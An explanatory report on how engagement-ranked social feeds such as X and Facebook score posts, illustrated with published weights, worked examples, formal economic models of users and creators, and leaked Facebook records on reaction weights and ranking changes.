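# How ranked feeds amplify rage bait and inaccurate video, and proposals to rank by what people and groups say they want

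## How a feed ranks posts and videos

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts or videos that a platform shows each user. The simplest kind shows posts from the accounts the user follows, newest first. Most large platforms now use engagement-based ranking, in which software predicts how a user will react to each available item, such as by watching, liking, replying or sharing, and puts the items with the highest predicted engagement first. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026), a study of feeds that users build for themselves, lists X, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok among the platforms that rely on this method.

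Companies have a commercial reason to rank feeds, since advertisers pay for attention and ranked feeds hold more of it. Twitter, now called X, kept one group of users on a newest-first feed as a long-running comparison. In November 2021, that group had about 38% fewer post views a day than users with ranked feeds, according to figures that El Malki and colleagues cite.

Critics say that the same method favours content that angers or misleads. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a guide for platforms and policymakers, links it to the spread of low-quality information, overuse and polarization. The ranking could be causing these harms, or it could merely be passing along what people were already posting and looking for.

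### From a few thousand posts to thirty-five

X has published much of the code behind its main feed, For You, so outsiders can follow the process in some detail. *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* quotes Twitter's own description from 2023, in which the system collected candidate posts from several sources, ranked each one with a machine-learning model, then applied filters, for example against posts from accounts the user had blocked. X has since rebuilt the system around a single large model, but the outline is much the same. The numbers below come from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted walkthrough of the August 2026 code.

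When a user opens the feed, the system gathers a few thousand candidate posts. One component, Thunder, supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another, Phoenix, searches the rest of the platform for posts that look promising for this user, based on a learned profile and recent activity.

The model then makes about sixty predictions for every candidate. It estimates the chance that this user will like the post, reply to it, repost it, copy its link or follow its author. It also estimates the chance of unwelcome outcomes, such as the user muting the author or reporting the post. A few of the predictions are amounts, such as how many seconds the user will spend looking at the post.

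A formula turns all of this into one number:

**score = sum of (weight of a reaction × its predicted probability)**

The model learns the probabilities from past behaviour, and people at the company choose the weights. A positive weight raises the score of a post that is likely to get that reaction, and a negative weight lowers it. Facebook has also given different reactions different weights. Because the probabilities are specific to each user, the same post can score high for one person and low for another.

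X makes several adjustments after computing the sum. It multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the post comes from an account the user doesn't follow, or if it is a reply or repost from an account the user does follow. If one author has several candidate posts, the top one keeps its full score, the next keeps 62.5%, the one after that 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. X also spreads out posts that are too similar. It can move one post from a small account with few views so far up to around fifteenth place, so that new material gets seen.

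X keeps fifty posts after scoring and shows thirty-five. It keeps the extra fifteen because its visibility checks run after ranking and remove some posts altogether. The checks are stricter for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so a post can reach only its author's followers.

### A worked score

The weights Twitter published in 2023 are out of date, but they make a simple example. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* reproduced the parameter list from the company's repository on GitHub, a code-sharing site. A like had a weight of 0.5, a retweet 1.0 and a reply 13.5. The *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a web page about the same release, gives the same weights for likes and replies, and a total of 15 predicted reactions per post.

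Take two imaginary posts and, to keep the sums short, only two of the reactions. The calm post is a photograph of a restored railway station. The model gives it a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply:

(0.5 × 0.10) + (13.5 × 0.005) = 0.05 + 0.0675 = **0.1175**

The provocative post declares that people who take the train are parasites. Its chance of a like is only 2%, but its chance of a reply is 3%:

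(0.5 × 0.02) + (13.5 × 0.03) = 0.01 + 0.405 = **0.415**

The provocative post scores about three and a half times as high, although the user is only one-fifth as likely to like it. It scores higher because the formula gives replies a large weight and the example assumes that provocation draws replies, not because the formula refers to anger. With these probabilities, the provocative post ranks higher whenever a reply counts for more than 3.2 likes. The probabilities are invented, and it would take evidence to show whether real provocative posts get similar predictions.

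Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that one user will take an action, not a count of reactions that have already happened, so a weight of 13.5 for replies never meant that one reply received was worth 27 likes received. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that, according to comments in X's newer code, rare actions have such small probabilities that they would barely affect a post's score without a large weight. A high weight on replies may therefore partly reflect how seldom people reply.

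### What X has disclosed since

Twitter changed its ranking weights even within 2023. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, used an early version of the documentation, in which a reply counted as much as 27 retweets and a reply that the post's author answered counted as much as 75. *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, noted that the company had already changed the file once since releasing it, and that platforms often adjust such weights.

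In January 2026 X released the code of its rebuilt system, in which a model derived from Grok, the language model of its sister company xAI, predicts users' reactions. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported that Elon Musk, X's owner, promised a new release every four weeks. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, found that the release lacked the weights, which would have been the most informative part. *X just open sourced its algorithm* found them still missing in May.

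They arrived in August 2026. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, relaying a TechCrunch report, put the enlarged codebase at 10 to 15 times its earlier size. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, listed the main values: about 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, a quote or a share by private message, 4 for following the author, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Here are the two imaginary posts under each set of weights, again counting only likes and replies:

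| Weights | Calm post | Provocative post | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 (like 0.5, reply 27) | 0.185 | 0.82 | 4.4 |
| Revised 2023 (like 0.5, reply 13.5) | 0.1175 | 0.415 | 3.5 |
| August 2026 (like 0.5, reply 5) | 0.075 | 0.16 | 2.1 |

The provocative post's advantage shrinks as the reply weight falls, but it does not disappear. Negative weights can reverse it. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a commentary on each release of the code by an X user named Mick, gives the August weight for a tap on "not interested" as −43.2. At that weight, the provocative post would lose its lead if its chance of a "not interested" tap were 0.2 percentage points higher than the calm post's. The ranking therefore depends a good deal on how often people tap the button and how well the model predicts those taps.

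The weights have kept changing. In October Musk announced that X would stop relying primarily on likes, reposts and replies, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. When Mick read the code in early December, he still found points for many kinds of reactions, with a like up to 0.708 and "not interested" at −55.72. He also found a new label for posts that push people to reply. X says predicted replies stop counting towards the rank of a post with this label, but the last switch needed to activate this is not in the public code, and Mick could only guess that it was on.

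Several commenters on Slashdot pointed out that nobody outside X can confirm that the site runs the published code. The releases are good evidence of how this kind of system works, but weaker evidence of what any user saw on a given day.

### Why short-video feeds work differently

On TikTok and in the Reels section of Instagram, a video fills the screen and plays automatically, and the viewer watches or swipes to the next one. Most viewers never like or reply, but the app records how long each one watches, so watch time is the most plentiful signal for ranking. It enters the same formula as a predicted number of seconds instead of a probability.

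On X, a platform built mainly for text, the August code gave each predicted second of viewing a weight of 0.004. Thirty predicted seconds therefore added 0.12 to a post's score, as much as a 24% chance of a like and more than the calm post got from likes and replies together. These figures are calculated from the published weights, and the model may rescale its predictions before the formula uses them. A feed that gave viewing time more weight would depend less on other reactions.

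Watch time is also harder to interpret than a like. The same number of seconds can mean that a person found a video useful, was infuriated by it, or kept waiting for a punchline that never came.

Following accounts matters less in these feeds. A newest-first feed is empty until the user picks some accounts, whereas a short-video feed can start from a few swipes and draw on videos from anyone. As a result, a large following guarantees a video maker less, and a stranger's clip can reach a huge audience if early viewers keep watching. El Malki and colleagues place feeds on two scales, from generic to personalized and from intentional (the user sets it up) to emergent (it grows out of behaviour). They put Twitter's old chronological feed at the generic and intentional ends, and TikTok's For You feed at the personalized and emergent ends.

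X has been moving the same way. *How Musk is turning X into a more racist Instagram* (Ecarma, 2026), published in a newsletter hostile to Musk, reported that in November 2026 X began testing "Videos for you", a row of looping vertical clips that an algorithm selects.

### What ranking adds, and compared with what

Amplification is the extra exposure that a ranking system gives to content relative to a named baseline feed, usually one that shows the newest posts from followed accounts. If angry posts make up 12% of what people see in the ranked feed and 8% of what they would have seen in the baseline, the ranking has raised their share by half.

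How much a feed appears to amplify a post depends on the baseline feed used for comparison, and no baseline is neutral. A newest-first feed gives more space to accounts that post more often, which is why the Knight-Georgetown Institute warns that chronological feeds can favour spammers. Short video may have no natural baseline, because many viewers follow few accounts.

Prevalence, a separate measure, is the share of a defined sample of content, often weighted by views, that has some property such as being false. A platform could have a high prevalence of false videos without amplifying them, if its users would have seen just as many in the baseline feed. It could also strongly amplify a kind of content that remains rare.

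### What people do and what they say they want

The scoring formula relies almost entirely on revealed preference, which is what people are assumed to want based on behaviour such as clicks and watch time. The alternative is stated preference, what people say they want when asked. The two often differ. The Knight-Georgetown Institute notes that most people have clicked on something on impulse and regretted it, and El Malki and colleagues describe a gap between how people use social media in the moment and how they later wish they had used it.

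A tap on "not interested" is both behaviour and a direct statement of preference, and X's formula gives it a heavy weight. But users can't use it to express a positive wish, such as more local news or fewer arguments about trains. Platforms can collect wishes like that through surveys, or let people act on them in a user-chosen feed, whose ranking rule the user selects, adjusts or writes.

A feed can also use the shared preferences of a cohort to help set its ranking. A cohort is a group of users defined by declared membership or similar answers. For example, the members of a gardening forum might agree to see fewer product promotions, and the feed would then show fewer to all of them. Bridging-based ranking favours content that wins approval from groups that usually disagree.

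### Rage bait and inaccurate video are separate problems

Rage bait is content made to provoke anger so that people react to it and spread it. Inaccurate video contains false or misleading factual claims, whether or not its maker meant to deceive. Many clips are both, but either can occur without the other.

An unedited clip of a councillor insulting a pensioner, posted with a caption designed to start a fight, is rage bait even though every fact in it is correct. A video in which a soft-spoken man claims that a herbal tea can replace blood pressure tablets is inaccurate but makes nobody angry. Viewers may watch it to the end, save it and send it to their parents, and some of them may stop taking their medicine.

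A fact-checker would flag the tea video but not the councillor clip. X's new label for posts that push people to reply would do roughly the opposite, penalizing provocation but not inaccuracy. If the label cancels reply points as described, and if the system applies it to the provocative post about trains, that post's score under the 2023 weights falls from 0.415 to 0.01. The tea video's score would barely change, because it comes from watch time and shares. The label may also catch only some rage bait, since a post can enrage people without asking them to reply.

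Asking people what they want can also miss inaccurate videos, because viewers who believe a video have no reason to object to it and may well ask for more like it. It can help with rage bait, since people who are tired of being angry can say so and a feed can act on their answers.

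## Models of why engagement can diverge from what people want

If people always did what they wanted to do, a feed's ranking algorithm could infer what they want from their behavior. Economists and computer scientists have built formal models of what happens when people don't. These models can show that a ranking rule would leave users worse off under certain assumptions, and can suggest data that would test those assumptions. They don't measure how often the problem occurs on real platforms, so the results below are weaker evidence than a measurement would be.

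### One more video

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, consider a platform that only wants to make its users happy. It still goes wrong because it can measure how long people stay but not whether they are glad they stayed. They compare it to a party host who refills an empty bowl of crisps without knowing whether the guest loved them or was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

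The model splits each user into two selves. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen, and if an item appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one. If the item doesn't appeal to it, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, taking into account the risk of getting hooked.

Four quantities describe a session:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as that self still wants to be there.
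- W is the value of what the user could have done elsewhere in the time it takes to view one item.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

The first part of the session lasts until the reflective self has had enough. On average that takes 1/(1 − q) items, each with a net benefit of v − W. The user then keeps watching for as long as items keep hooking the impulsive self, which adds p/(1 − p) items on average. Each of these costs W and gives nothing back. Adding the two parts together:

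**items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)**

**net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)**

The platform observes only the first quantity. A rise in p increases the number of items viewed and reduces the benefit.

Suppose an item is worth 3, the user's time is worth 1 per item, and q is 0.5. This is what happens as the videos become more moreish:

| Chance that an item hooks the user (p) | Items viewed | Net benefit |
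|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the user would view eleven items at a net loss of 5, so the reflective self never opens the app. A platform testing increasingly moreish videos would see viewing triple and then collapse, a pattern that Kleinberg and colleagues liken to going "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness changes, the setting with the most viewing always leaves the user with a net benefit of zero.

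Suppose the platform improves its videos instead, so that q rises to 0.8 while p stays at zero. The user views five items, as in the third row of the table, but gets a benefit of 10 rather than 1. The platform can't distinguish the two cases by session length alone.

Moreishness is not always bad in this model, since what hooks people may also please them. If an item's value rises from 3 to 4 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, the net benefit rises from 4 to 5. If value keeps rising at that rate as p increases further, the net benefit then falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.88 and the user is viewing nine or ten items.

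Viewing time can also be a misleading measure of what people want when nobody watches on impulse. Stretching a repair tutorial from two parts to five keeps people watching longer, but makes each part worth less. After subtracting 1 for each part watched, two parts worth 3 each give a net benefit of 4, while five parts worth 1.5 each give 2.5.

Whether engagement is a good guide therefore depends on the content. Kleinberg and colleagues show that ranking by engagement comes close to the best outcome for users if no item is very moreish and all items have similar value. They suggest that a platform could check how well engagement works for its own feed by surveying people after sessions of different lengths, asking how long they had meant to stay, or inserting a break. People who are still interested will carry on after a break, while people who are merely hooked get a chance to leave. If breaks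 made little difference and people were happier after long sessions than after short ones, that would be evidence against the model's explanation for that feed.

Those tests do not check the model's assumption that only the reflective self's judgement counts. Under that assumption, someone who stays up until one in the morning enjoying snooker trick shots gets no value from any shot after their reflective self wants to stop. The model also defines value as the user perceives it, so it can describe rage bait that people regret watching, but it would count the herbal tea video from the previous section as valuable to a viewer who believed it.

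### Training the feed by refusing

A user who understands this could try to improve what the feed shows next by choosing what to open with that in mind. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the two-selves model to users who do this.

Suppose tempting videos hold a user for ten minutes on average and useful ones for four. A feed that maximizes viewing time will switch to the useful ones only if the user opens fewer than 40% of the tempting ones. Each time the user skips a tempting video, they give up a little pleasure now and benefit only later. Shirali proves that users whose foresight exceeds a certain threshold can steer the feed towards their interests, while the feed steers everyone else towards its own objective. The threshold can be high, but a small signal that takes the user some effort, such as an extra click, lowers it substantially.

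The "not interested" button on X is roughly such a signal. A platform could test the prediction by making the button easier to find and checking whether people's feeds moved closer to what they said they wanted. In the model, the reflective self fully controls whether to start an item, which poorly describes a feed where the next video plays automatically.

### When makers adapt to the ranking

People who post for an audience also respond to what the ranking rewards. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who compete for a place in the feed. Each creator chooses how much effort to put into quality and how much into tricks, such as sensational wording. Both raise engagement, but tricks do so with less effort. Users benefit from quality and dislike tricks. The platform recommends the most engaging post that a user would still be willing to view.

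In a simple model, engagement equals quality plus tricks, and the user's benefit equals 1 plus quality minus tricks. Adding quality takes effort, but adding tricks does not. A post with neither has an engagement score of 0 and gives the user a benefit of 1. A rival post with one unit of tricks raises engagement to 1 and outranks it, but cuts the benefit to 0. Another creator adds half a unit of quality, which allows one and a half units of tricks without pushing the benefit below 0. That post has an engagement score of 2, and the user's benefit is still 0.

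Competition pushes creators to use as many tricks as users will tolerate. If the platform picked posts at random, neither tricks nor quality would help a creator get chosen, and users would receive the plain post with its benefit of 1. Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement-based ranking leaves users worse off than random selection if all users are alike and the baseline is above zero.

That result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. If the baseline is zero or below, users get no benefit under either system. If there are two kinds of users who differ in their tolerance for tricks, engagement-based ranking can beat random selection, because a post that the less tolerant user will barely accept can still give the other some benefit. Clickbait also works largely because users can't judge a post before viewing it, but the model assumes they can.

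The model also predicts that quality and tricks should rise together, since a better post can contain more tricks before people give up on it. Immorlica and colleagues tested this with a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, treating likes as a sign of quality and the author's apparent anger as a sign of tricks. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in ranked feeds and 0.09 in newest-first feeds, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. But likes are also a form of engagement, so the results fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that anger attracts likes.

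In the version with identical users, making tricks take more effort lowers the average quality of what people view, because creators still need tricks to compete and have less effort left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues infer that publishing a ranking formula, as Twitter did in 2023, might improve quality by saving creators the work of figuring it out. Users may not gain much from this, because when tricks take no effort, they cancel out the whole benefit of the extra quality.

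A better test of the model would follow creators after a platform changes its weights. If posts designed to draw replies stayed as common after the platform sharply cut the weight on replies, creators would not be adapting as the model assumes. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026), a study of people who build feeds on the social network Bluesky, cites earlier research in which pressure to perform for an algorithm made creators' posts more alike. That research supports the idea that creators adapt, but not the specific mix of quality and tricks in the model.

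Ordinary users may adapt to the ranking without any strategy, by copying what looks normal. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four studies with 7,295 participants in a simulated social network. Engagement-based ranking filled feeds with moral and emotional political posts that sided with the participant's own group. Participants then overestimated how normal such posts were, and this was linked to a stronger intention to post them. The studies measured intentions in a simulation, not how much people post on real platforms.

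If makers adapt, comparing a ranked feed with a baseline feed on the same day will miss part of the effect, because both feeds draw on the same supply of posts. In the previous section's example, angry posts made up 12% of the ranked feed and 8% of the baseline. Without the ranked feed, fewer people might have written angry posts, and the baseline figure might have been 5%.

### Agreement and learning

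A feed can also give people what they enjoy and still leave them misinformed. In *Feed for Good*, Miguel Risco and Manuel Lleonart-Anguix model a platform whose users like to conform, and show that the best feed for engagement differs from the best feed for learning. The two could differ, for example, if people engage more with posts that match their own views, because such posts tend to teach them little.

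Suppose a woman who takes the 6 a.m. tram thinks trams run about 4 minutes late. Two other early passengers say 4 and 5 minutes, and two rush-hour passengers say 9 and 10. The true average over the day is 7. If the feed shows her the early passengers and she averages their figures with her own, she gets 4.3 minutes and feels that she was right. If it shows her the rush-hour passengers, she gets 7.7, which is much closer to the true average, but she has to read two people who disagree with her.

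The example assumes that people prefer posts they agree with. If they instead engage more with posts that contradict them, perhaps to argue, the most engaging feed would show them more disagreement. Rage bait can work this way, as when a post insulting train passengers draws replies from them. It can also work through agreement, when people share their anger at the other side with their own side, as with the moral and emotional posts in the simulated network. Researchers could tell which pattern is more common from records of whose posts a ranked feed adds compared with a baseline feed.

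The claim about learning has some experimental support. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) describes a controlled experiment with about 1,500 participants, which found that small changes to how posts were sampled and ranked affected what people came to believe. A University of Copenhagen release about the same work, *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized*, reports that a personalized feed ranked by engagement led to more polarized and less accurate beliefs. Jason Burton, one of the researchers, noted that such feeds can still feel informative. These results fit the model but don't by themselves show that a taste for conformity was the cause.

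In *Ranking for Engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025) reach a similar conclusion by modelling how a ranking and its users affect each other. In their model, giving more weight to likes and shares raises engagement but also increases misinformation and polarization. If a platform cut those weights and misinformation did not fall, that would be evidence against the model.

### How far to trust behaviour

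Some people defend behaviour as a measure of what users want, partly because what people say can mislead too. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), summarizing research on the subject, notes that stated preferences tend to reflect ideals, intentions or socially desirable answers. A man might say in a survey that he wants more history documentaries and then spend the evening on celebrity gossip. He may be acting against his better judgement, or he may enjoy the gossip and not want to admit it. The two-selves model rules out the second explanation by assumption.

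Stated interests can also be too narrow. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the news topics that 698 people said interested them with what they clicked on. People usually named the topic they read most, but their stated interests left out much of the variety in what they read.

Retention, meaning whether people keep coming back, challenges the critics more seriously. Cunningham reports in *Ranking by Engagement* that people with engagement-ranked feeds consistently return more over the long run than people with newest-first feeds. Jonathan Stray makes the same point in Tech Policy Press' *ranking content on signals other than user engagement*, and adds that ranking by engagement is not universally bad for users. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so a feed should lose visitors if all the extra viewing it produces is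 unwanted. Higher retention is therefore evidence that ranked feeds give many people something they value. That evidence is weaker if people open the app out of habit, which the model leaves out, or because their friends are there.

Cunningham also reports that platforms could raise retention further by combining predicted engagement with predictions of quality. Users' behaviour over months gave platforms information that clicks had not. But he distinguishes low-quality material such as clickbait, which drives people away, from "sensitive" material such as bad language and partisan speech, which often keeps them. Platforms that asked users directly about sensitive material were often disappointed to find fairly positive attitudes. Asking people what they want might therefore not produce a very different feed for some of the material critics object to.

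Economists have tried to measure how much people gain from rankings based on their behaviour. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes a field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalized rankings brought consumers substantial but uneven gains compared with a uniform list of bestsellers. The experiment measured consumer surplus, which economists usually infer from people's choices, so the result depends on the assumption that those choices reflect what people want.

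The economist Amartya Sen raised a philosophical objection to that assumption in the 1970s. He argued that we can't infer people's preferences from their actions alone and also need introspection and discussion. *Recommended Selves* (2026) applies his argument and is concerned with second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. Clicks are a poor guide to whether someone wishes, for example, to be less interested in celebrity divorces.

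Behaviour reveals a preference only if people have had varied things to choose from, as *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) shows in a formal model. If every cooking video in a feed has a shouting presenter, the platform can't tell whether viewers like the cooking or the shouting. Showing them some quiet cooking videos would help the platform find out, but a feed that ranks strictly by predicted engagement may never show any.

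Asking people what they want works better when the question is specific. In *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), a study of users of the film recommendation site MovieLens, people's guesses about how they would rate a particular film predicted their later ratings better than all of the recommender's signals combined. This is evidence that stated preferences are more than wishful thinking, at least for films, where few people have much reason to pretend. But the later ratings were also stated, so the study doesn't show that people's guesses would predict what they watch. Users also didn't answer most of the site's requests for a guess.

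## What company records show about ranking choices

The models above predict trouble if platforms chase engagement and creators adapt to it. Leaked documents, court filings and former employees' accounts give some idea of whether companies saw this happen. These records can establish what happened in a particular case, what the people in charge knew and what they decided, but not how common the problem is or whether it persists today. The people who leak or sue also choose which cases the public hears about.

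Facebook is the best-documented case, largely because Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked a large set of internal documents in 2021.

### The 2018 change

In late 2017, people on Facebook were commenting, liking and resharing less. Metz reported for CNN Business that the company responded that December with a plan to rank its News Feed around a new metric, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). The change took effect in early 2018.

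Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported the point values Facebook assigned to interactions in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or reshare earned thirty. Facebook then multiplied the points depending on whether the two people were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

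Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change as a sacrifice for users' well-being. He said watching video passively was worse for people than interacting with friends, and he expected time on the site to fall. Internal memos show a second motive, a fear that people who interacted less would eventually leave. The motives are compatible, and an employee mentioned both in a training video.

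The change mostly worked commercially. In tests from August 2018, people spent less time on the site, as predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved.

The effect on users is less clear. In surveys that summer, many people felt that their feeds had got worse. But *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites a Facebook test in which the new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. It also cites a survey of 100,000 people that found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. These two studies deserve more weight than the summer surveys because they had comparison groups. They suggest that the change did little for well-being, which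 Zuckerberg had promised to improve, and did no harm large enough for a survey to detect.

### What publishers and parties did

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, then head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that its new ranking rewarded divisive material. He cited a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. Meanwhile, the company's posts about animals and self-care did poorly. Peretti said his staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform".

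Political parties told Facebook's researchers similar things. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from evenly split between positive and negative to 80% negative because of the change. Parties in Spain said they tried to avoid harsh attacks on opponents but ended up using them because they worked. Parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints.

These accounts fit the prediction that creators adapt to a ranking formula, and the Polish team described changing its own behaviour. But they are recollections from people with a stake in the explanation. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party that attacks its rivals may prefer to blame an algorithm. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a count by Constella Intelligence, a digital risk firm, which found 43% more insults and threats on Spanish political pages over the 15 months after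 the Catalan clashes of autumn 2017. The dispute over Catalan independence alone could explain that rise. A count of the same parties' posts on Facebook and on another platform, before and after the ranking change, would be better evidence.

Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, said a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions", some of which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is a reasonable answer to the charge that Facebook created polarization, but it doesn't address the narrower complaint that the new points gave publishers and parties a reason to be nastier.

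### How much an angry face was worth

In 2016, Facebook added five emoji reactions beside the like button: "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* that from 2017 the ranking counted each reaction as five likes. Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji took an extra step, so it probably reflected a stronger response. An employee warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait.

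Users had little way of knowing this. Facebook told the news site Mashable in 2017 that reactions counted "a little more than likes". Zuckerberg encouraged people to use the angry face to show they disliked something, although doing so led Facebook to show them more posts like it.

Some commentators thought the Post had made too much of anger. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that all five reactions had the same weight, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that people used "love" far more often. Weekly figures in a 2020 document support them, with 429 million clicks on "angry", 11 billion on "love" and 63 billion on "like". At five points per reaction, "angry" would have supplied under 2% of the points from these three buttons.

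But Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on political misinformation, low-quality news and posts against vaccines. The weight given to angry reactions can therefore make a large difference to how those posts rank, even if it makes little difference to most posts.

Facebook lowered the weight in stages. Imagine a family photograph with a 10% chance of a like, and a furious political post with a 2% chance of a like and a 5% chance of an angry reaction. If only these reactions counted, the photograph would score 0.10 throughout. The political post would score as follows:

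| When | Weight of "angry" (a like = 1) | Political post's score |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 0.27 |
| 2018 | 4 | 0.22 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 0.095 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 0.02 |

With these invented probabilities, the political post stays ahead until 2020. Staff had suggested larger cuts well before then. A July 2019 proposal would have cut the weight of several reactions to that of a like or to zero, but at the last minute Facebook dropped a plan to do this worldwide. A staff member later wrote that the company had chosen caution, meaning that it preferred not to treat some emotions as better than others.

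The earlier findings, along with research showing that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, finally persuaded the company to set the weight to zero. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing material and graphic violence, and were just as active as before.

This is more informative than the complaints from publishers, because Facebook changed the ranking and measured what happened. It suggests that some of the harm came from the formula itself, and that the company lost little by removing it. But the result is hard to attribute to the angry reaction alone, because in the same round of changes Facebook raised the value of "love" and "sad" to two likes and stopped giving points to single-character comments, such as a full stop, which had been worth fifteen likes. Merrill and Oremus also don't say how large the improvement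 was.

### Demotions and reshares

Facebook also tried to demote bad posts after scoring them, but this didn't always work. An average post scored a few hundred points, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion. Halving a billion-point score still left the post with 500 million points, enough to put it at the top of a feed.

Live video had a similar problem. Facebook gave it a weight of up to 600 to get more people to stream, and that weight helped several low-quality videos spread extremely fast. Facebook capped the weight at 60 after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021.

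The company's integrity team, the staff responsible for the trustworthiness of content, worried about reshared posts because misinformation and violent material were unusually common in them. The team focused on a part of the formula called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's rank in a person's feed if people further along the chain were likely to comment on it or share it after that person reshared it.

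In early tests, reducing this boost for political and health posts cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. The team wanted a broader change. Anna Stepanov, who led the work, wrote after a meeting that Zuckerberg was open to testing one but that Facebook wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

Her memo is good evidence that Facebook's leaders knew about a trade-off and limited what they would give up, although it records her account of the meeting, not his. It doesn't show that the broader change would have helped as much as the narrow one.

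In 2021 Facebook went further and stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of News Feed ranking, said that for sensitive topics the disadvantages of engagement-based metrics outweighed the benefits. He also said that people will exploit any optimization to some extent, and that the integrity team existed to find and limit such problems.

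### What people from eight companies agreed on

One company's records can't show whether other companies had the same experience. The paper by Cunningham and colleagues came out of a day-long workshop held to find out. It brought together 18 people from seven large platforms, three universities and a research institute, along with former employees of an eighth platform. The named co-authors include staff of LinkedIn and Pinterest, Jonathan Stray of UC Berkeley, and Ravi Iyer, who had worked at Meta, Facebook's parent company.

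The organizers drafted 20 propositions beforehand, and the group spent eight hours refining them and looking for consensus. The discussion was off the record, so the paper gives public evidence for each proposition where it exists. Readers can't check the private experience behind the consensus.

Participants agreed that engagement-based ranking improves retention. In one Facebook test of a partly chronological feed, time on the site had fallen 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended.

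They also thought that reactions requiring more time or effort were better signs that a user would return. A long comment was a better sign than a short one, and a bookmark or follow was a better sign than a click. This makes Facebook's thirty points for a comment look less arbitrary, though the effort put into a comment doesn't show whether it is friendly.

Participants generally backed the claim, mentioned earlier, that adding quality to the ranking can raise retention further. "Quality" here means a score that doesn't depend on who is viewing, such as a rating for clickbait, spam or how informative a post is. The paper gives two main tests:

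- Facebook removed many of its quality terms for a random group of users. After a month, they saw about 0.4% more posts than other users. After two years, they were less active.
- YouTube lowered the rank of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above the comparison group's.

In both tests, the early result was misleading. Iyer told Tech Policy Press that it is hard to persuade a team to accept worse figures now for a benefit that may take two years to appear. Cunningham and colleagues report that companies usually run tests for only one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch a feature. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* adds that many companies tie staff targets and bonuses to engagement, and that most run no comparison longer than a quarter. A company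 could therefore keep a worse feed without anyone choosing to harm users, because its tests ended before the loss appeared.

The participants also reported that low-quality posts often attract more engagement, especially on politics and health. Part of this pattern could be an artifact of ranking. Suppose a feed adds an engagement score to a quality score and shows only posts that total at least 10. A post with a quality score of 2 needs an engagement score of at least 8 to appear, while a post with a quality score of 8 needs only 2. Among the posts people see, those with the lowest quality will therefore tend to have the highest engagement, even if the two scores are unrelated across all posts.

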